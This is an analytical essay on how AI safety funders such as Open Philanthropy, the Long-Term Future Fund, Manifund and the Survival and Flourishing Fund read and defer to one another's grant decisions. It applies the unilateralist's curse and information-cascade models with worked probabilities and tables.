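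Open Philanthropy's refusals are especially hard to interpret. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF while also working at Open Philanthropy, said she wouldn't strongly infer that a project was a poor use of money just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*). She estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. At the time, Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants.

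A year later, Open Philanthropy said that most guesses about why it had declined a project were wrong. Very often, it said, it thought the project was good but that it was the wrong funder or had other priorities that quarter. In its 2025 guidance, Manifund also advised regrantors not to infer too much from the absence of an Open Philanthropy grant, because Open Philanthropy may decline a good project over reputational risk, lack information or be "just wrong" about the project's value.

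*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests a partial remedy. Open Philanthropy could publish a list of projects that its grantmakers think are worth funding but that Dustin Moskovitz doesn't want to support. Other donors would then know that these projects weren't turned down because the grantmakers thought they were bad. Coefficient Giving already does something like this privately for the donors it advises, but a public list would also reach donors who don't want its advice. Some groups might not want to be listed, since it would show that the field's largest donor prefers not to be associated with them.

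### How costly are bad grants?

Someone from Manifund replied to Zhang that adverse selection probably wasn't worth much of Manifund's effort. They compared early grants to early investments in startups, where missing the one great success is far worse than backing many failures. For example, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and a program called EA Bahamas both rejected the prediction site Manifold, but Scott Alexander funded it through his grants program.

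Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can do further harm, for example by funding outreach by someone combative and unconvincing or a researcher who handles dangerous information carelessly.

The Manifund commenter answered with two invented sets of 100 projects:

- In one set, a single project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 do nothing. Funding everything produces a net gain of 600.
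- In the other set, two projects are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and the rest do nothing. Funding everything produces a net loss of 1,000.

The commenter believed that the best projects do more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often don't look promising at first. That seems right for small research stipends, which rarely hurt anyone. The assumption is riskier for political campaigns and work on biological weapons, so a funder can reasonably consult others about only some types of project.

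### Leaving a project to someone else

Mowshowitz is the most explicit about leaving some work for others to fund. In SFF's 2025 round, he gave low priority to training programs and to projects that support other projects, because he saw plenty of good direct work to fund and expected other people to favor training and support. His low ratings for such groups therefore don't necessarily reflect a low opinion of them.

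This works only if the other funders do what he expects. If all twelve of SFF's evaluators had left training programs for one another to fund, those programs would have received nothing, even if every evaluator liked them. Mowshowitz also criticizes donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" and give only when a project would otherwise collapse. He argues that these donors reward organizations for putting their best work at risk and punish those that protect it.

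Manifund asks its regrantors to avoid replacing Open Philanthropy's money. It expects that an organization that has raised over $1 million probably has a public record and fundraising staff, and that Open Philanthropy should already know about it. For example, Hubinger had funded the training program MATS, but Manifund would have preferred grants to the researchers he was mentoring there because they had less money and were less visible.

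A regrantor who follows this advice will avoid established organizations even when they are excellent, so low overlap between Manifund's grantees and Open Philanthropy's is only weak evidence that the two funders disagree about quality. Some regrantors also supported Lightcone Infrastructure after Good Ventures had stopped, which fits the same pattern.

### Referrals and shared applications

Funders sometimes send each other applications that they like but can't or don't want to pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists two grants worth $120,000 that the fund referred to private funders, alongside 27 grants of its own worth $1.65 million. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund referred another two grants to other funders for evaluation. These were worth $501,000, or about 4% of the $13.0 million it recommended in that period.

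These numbers are small, though they leave out informal suggestions. A referral carries a mild endorsement, but it isn't a request to defer, because the second funder still makes its own decision. If the second funder makes the grant, it may have trusted the LTFF or liked the project as much as the LTFF did.

In mid-2023 the LTFF was so short of money that it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. Its managers tried to refer some of them elsewhere. The LTFF wanted to fund these projects but couldn't, though another funder might have taken the delay as a sign that it had doubts about the applicants.

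Transferring applications to Open Philanthropy was difficult even though the LTFF's chair worked there. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, had the impression that Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating good applications the LTFF couldn't afford. The two funders were working out a way for the LTFF to share applications that Open Philanthropy would be free to ignore. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, guessed that if the LTFF's grantees went to Open Philanthropy instead, most would wait months for an answer or be told to try funders like the LTFF.

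Open Philanthropy also recommended grants to outside donors. In late 2024 it said that these donors turned down most of its recommendations, but that the recommendations often led to the organization being funded in the end. Both can be true when several donors consider the same project. If five donors each independently have a 30% chance of accepting, most answers will be no, but the project will find at least one donor 83% of the time. The refusals are fairly good evidence that these donors don't automatically follow Open Philanthropy's recommendations, although Open Philanthropy still chose which projects they heard about.

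Sharing applications became easier in 2026. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, the LTFF and the funding directory grantmaking.ai, so one application can reach many more people. *Closing the LTFF*, the August 2026 announcement of the fund's closure, says that its managers regularly advise new funds. Their advice can help a new fund avoid old mistakes, but a fund advised only by the same few managers will share their blind spots.

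### SFF's Advisory Organizations Panel

SFF's 2026 panel of nine outside organizations advises Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that decides whether to handle each grant. SFC invited organizations it had funded or worked with. For each of the 30 to 35 contested grants, they could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and could add comments.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the panel has no decision-making power. Early messages to evaluators had described it as a body that could vote to approve or veto grants. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake, which he blamed on confusion within the company. There is no public record of what the panel thought of the recommended grants that SFC refused to handle in 2026.

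Three of the four publicly named members (the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR AI) have received grants from Open Philanthropy. The fourth, the Foundation for American Innovation, has no confirmed Open Philanthropy grant, though most of its SFF money in 2026 came from Moskovitz. The other five members are anonymous, so nobody outside SFF can check who funds them.

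Past funding doesn't show that a member defers to Coefficient Giving. But SFC's rules for sharing opinions give members a reason not to criticize projects that a funder likes. SFC shows each member's individual answers only to its own staff and the round's funders, who in 2026 were Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and each of them is a current or possible future donor to the member. Some members will say what they think anyway, and it probably helps that the public can't see their answers.

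SFC typically tells evaluators how many panel members were for and against a grant. A 7–1 count could easily influence evaluators who haven't yet formed their own view. If they write down a rating before seeing the count, SFF gets both their independent opinion and the panel's, and can measure how much the panel influenced them.

SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic, because it thinks more AI-related grants would then carry serious risks.

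### The case for deference

Funders should pay attention to one another because any one of them can fund a harmful project after all the others have refused. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes situations like this, in which each of several people can act alone and all want what is best for everyone. Each person's estimate of an action's value contains some random error. The action happens if even one person thinks it is good, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

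Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The winner may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If a project's true value is −1 and the typical error in a funder's estimate (its standard deviation) is 1, a single funder wrongly approves the project about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder approves it rises to about 50% with four independent funders and 89% with thirteen, the number in Manifund's list, even if none of them is careless or selfish.

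"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests three remedies. People can share their information and reasoning. They can correct their own estimates by asking what the action would be worth if they were the only one who favored it. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act if their estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four. As a last resort, people can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, for example by majority vote.

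The next table applies the model to five funders, with a harmful project worth −1 and a good one worth +1.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 97% |
| One refusal blocks it | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote prevents nearly all the mistakes while blocking few good projects. Letting one refusal block a project stops many more good ones, and an AI safety funder who treats every refusal by Coefficient Giving as decisive gives it that veto. Bostrom and colleagues describe vetoes as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic person then decides. Their argument supports listening to all the other funders, including those who said yes, rather than following the largest one.

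The argument is also weaker for grants that are wasteful but not harmful. Zhang says most applicants are rejected because the expected results don't seem worth the cost, and only a minority raise serious concerns about harm. Funding a mediocre research project wastes money that could have done more good elsewhere, but other funders don't need to stop it.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a historical objection. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had held an imaginary vote among his colleagues. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may once have been strong enough to make a bias toward acting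 alone helpful. It is hard to say whether AI safety funders are currently too cautious or too bold, and the answer probably differs between research and politics.

### The case against deference

When later funders copy earlier ones, their decisions add no new judgement. Economists call this an information cascade. Zhang mentions it as a reason not to publish refusals. Mowshowitz advises donors to support people whose work they know personally, partly to avoid such cascades.

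In a simple example of deference, five funders consider a project in turn. Before anyone assesses it, the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each funder's private assessment is right 70% of the time. Each funder sees what the earlier ones decided but not why, and funds the project if it seems more likely to be good than bad.

1. The first funder has only its own assessment. It is negative, so the funder refuses.
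2. If the second funder's assessment is positive, the two cancel out, and we can assume it trusts its own. But its assessment is negative too, and it refuses.
3. The third funder's assessment is positive. Two negative assessments outweigh one positive one, so it also refuses.
4. The fourth and fifth funders have positive assessments as well. They know that the third would have refused whatever it thought, so its refusal tells them nothing, and they too go along with the first two.

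All five funders refuse the project, although three of them privately thought it was good. If they had shared their assessments, the three positive ones would have outweighed the two negative ones, giving the project a 70% chance of being good. An outsider who took the five refusals as independent would put the chance at 1.4%. But the refusals reflect only two assessments, so the chance based on them is 16%.

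The same assumptions give these probabilities for projects in general.

| | Five independent funders | Each sees earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All five refuse a good project | 0.2% | 9% |
| All five refuse a bad project | 17% | 49% |
| The fifth funder makes the right decision | 70% | 82% |

The fifth funder is right more often when it copies the others than when it decides alone. Copying also means that fewer bad projects get funded, but it makes a good project about 37 times as likely to go unfunded. A funder that wants to improve its own record should therefore pay attention to the others' decisions, while a donor that wants to catch the good projects Coefficient Giving misses should be reluctant to do so.

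Uninformative refusals should slow a cascade. Suppose that half the time, funders turn a project away without assessing it, because they are too busy or don't work in that area. One refusal then lowers the chance that the project is good from 50% to 43%, compared with 30% if funders assessed every project. A later funder who assesses the project positively should trust that assessment unless at least four others in a row have refused, rather than the two that would be enough if every refusal followed an assessment. Someone who ignores Bergal's warning about how few projects Open Philanthropy can examine will give up on good projects too early.

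Most refusals stay private, so donors who don't talk to other funders are more likely to copy approvals than refusals. Well-connected grantmakers have more opportunity to copy refusals too. grantmaking.ai plans to make both kinds of information more visible by letting experienced reviewers publish their favorite projects and applicants list the status of their applications elsewhere. It could limit copying by showing reviewers this information only after they have entered their own opinions.

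### How strong is the evidence?

The fund managers' statements are good evidence that funders heed one another's approvals and refusals and leave projects for one another to fund, because the managers are describing their own work, often in unflattering ways. But much of the detail comes from the LTFF in 2023, when money was scarce, and that fund has since closed. A donor in 2026 may have more money than it can spend on good applications, and so less reason to care what other funders think.

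There is no comparable evidence about how often funders agree independently. Funders seldom say that they reached a decision on their own, and independent decisions don't stand out in the grant data. Habryka said in 2023 that he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, which shows that at least one LTFF manager didn't closely follow its lead.

Agreement between funders can also be misleading even if they have had no contact. Evaluators who have read the same essays, or who work for several funders, may make the same mistakes without looking at one another's decisions. Zhang thinks well-coordinated funders may be especially prone to this. Grant records can't be used to distinguish shared assumptions from sound independent judgement, because both produce the same grants at about the same time.

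SFF and Lightcone Commons have the best opportunity to test whether funders defer to one another. Both already ask evaluators to rate each project numerically, so they could record the ratings before and after evaluators see each other's views. Lightcone Commons could also hide from a random half of its evaluators which applicants already have funding from Coefficient Giving. If the two halves rated those applicants about the same, knowing about the funding would have had little effect on the ratings.
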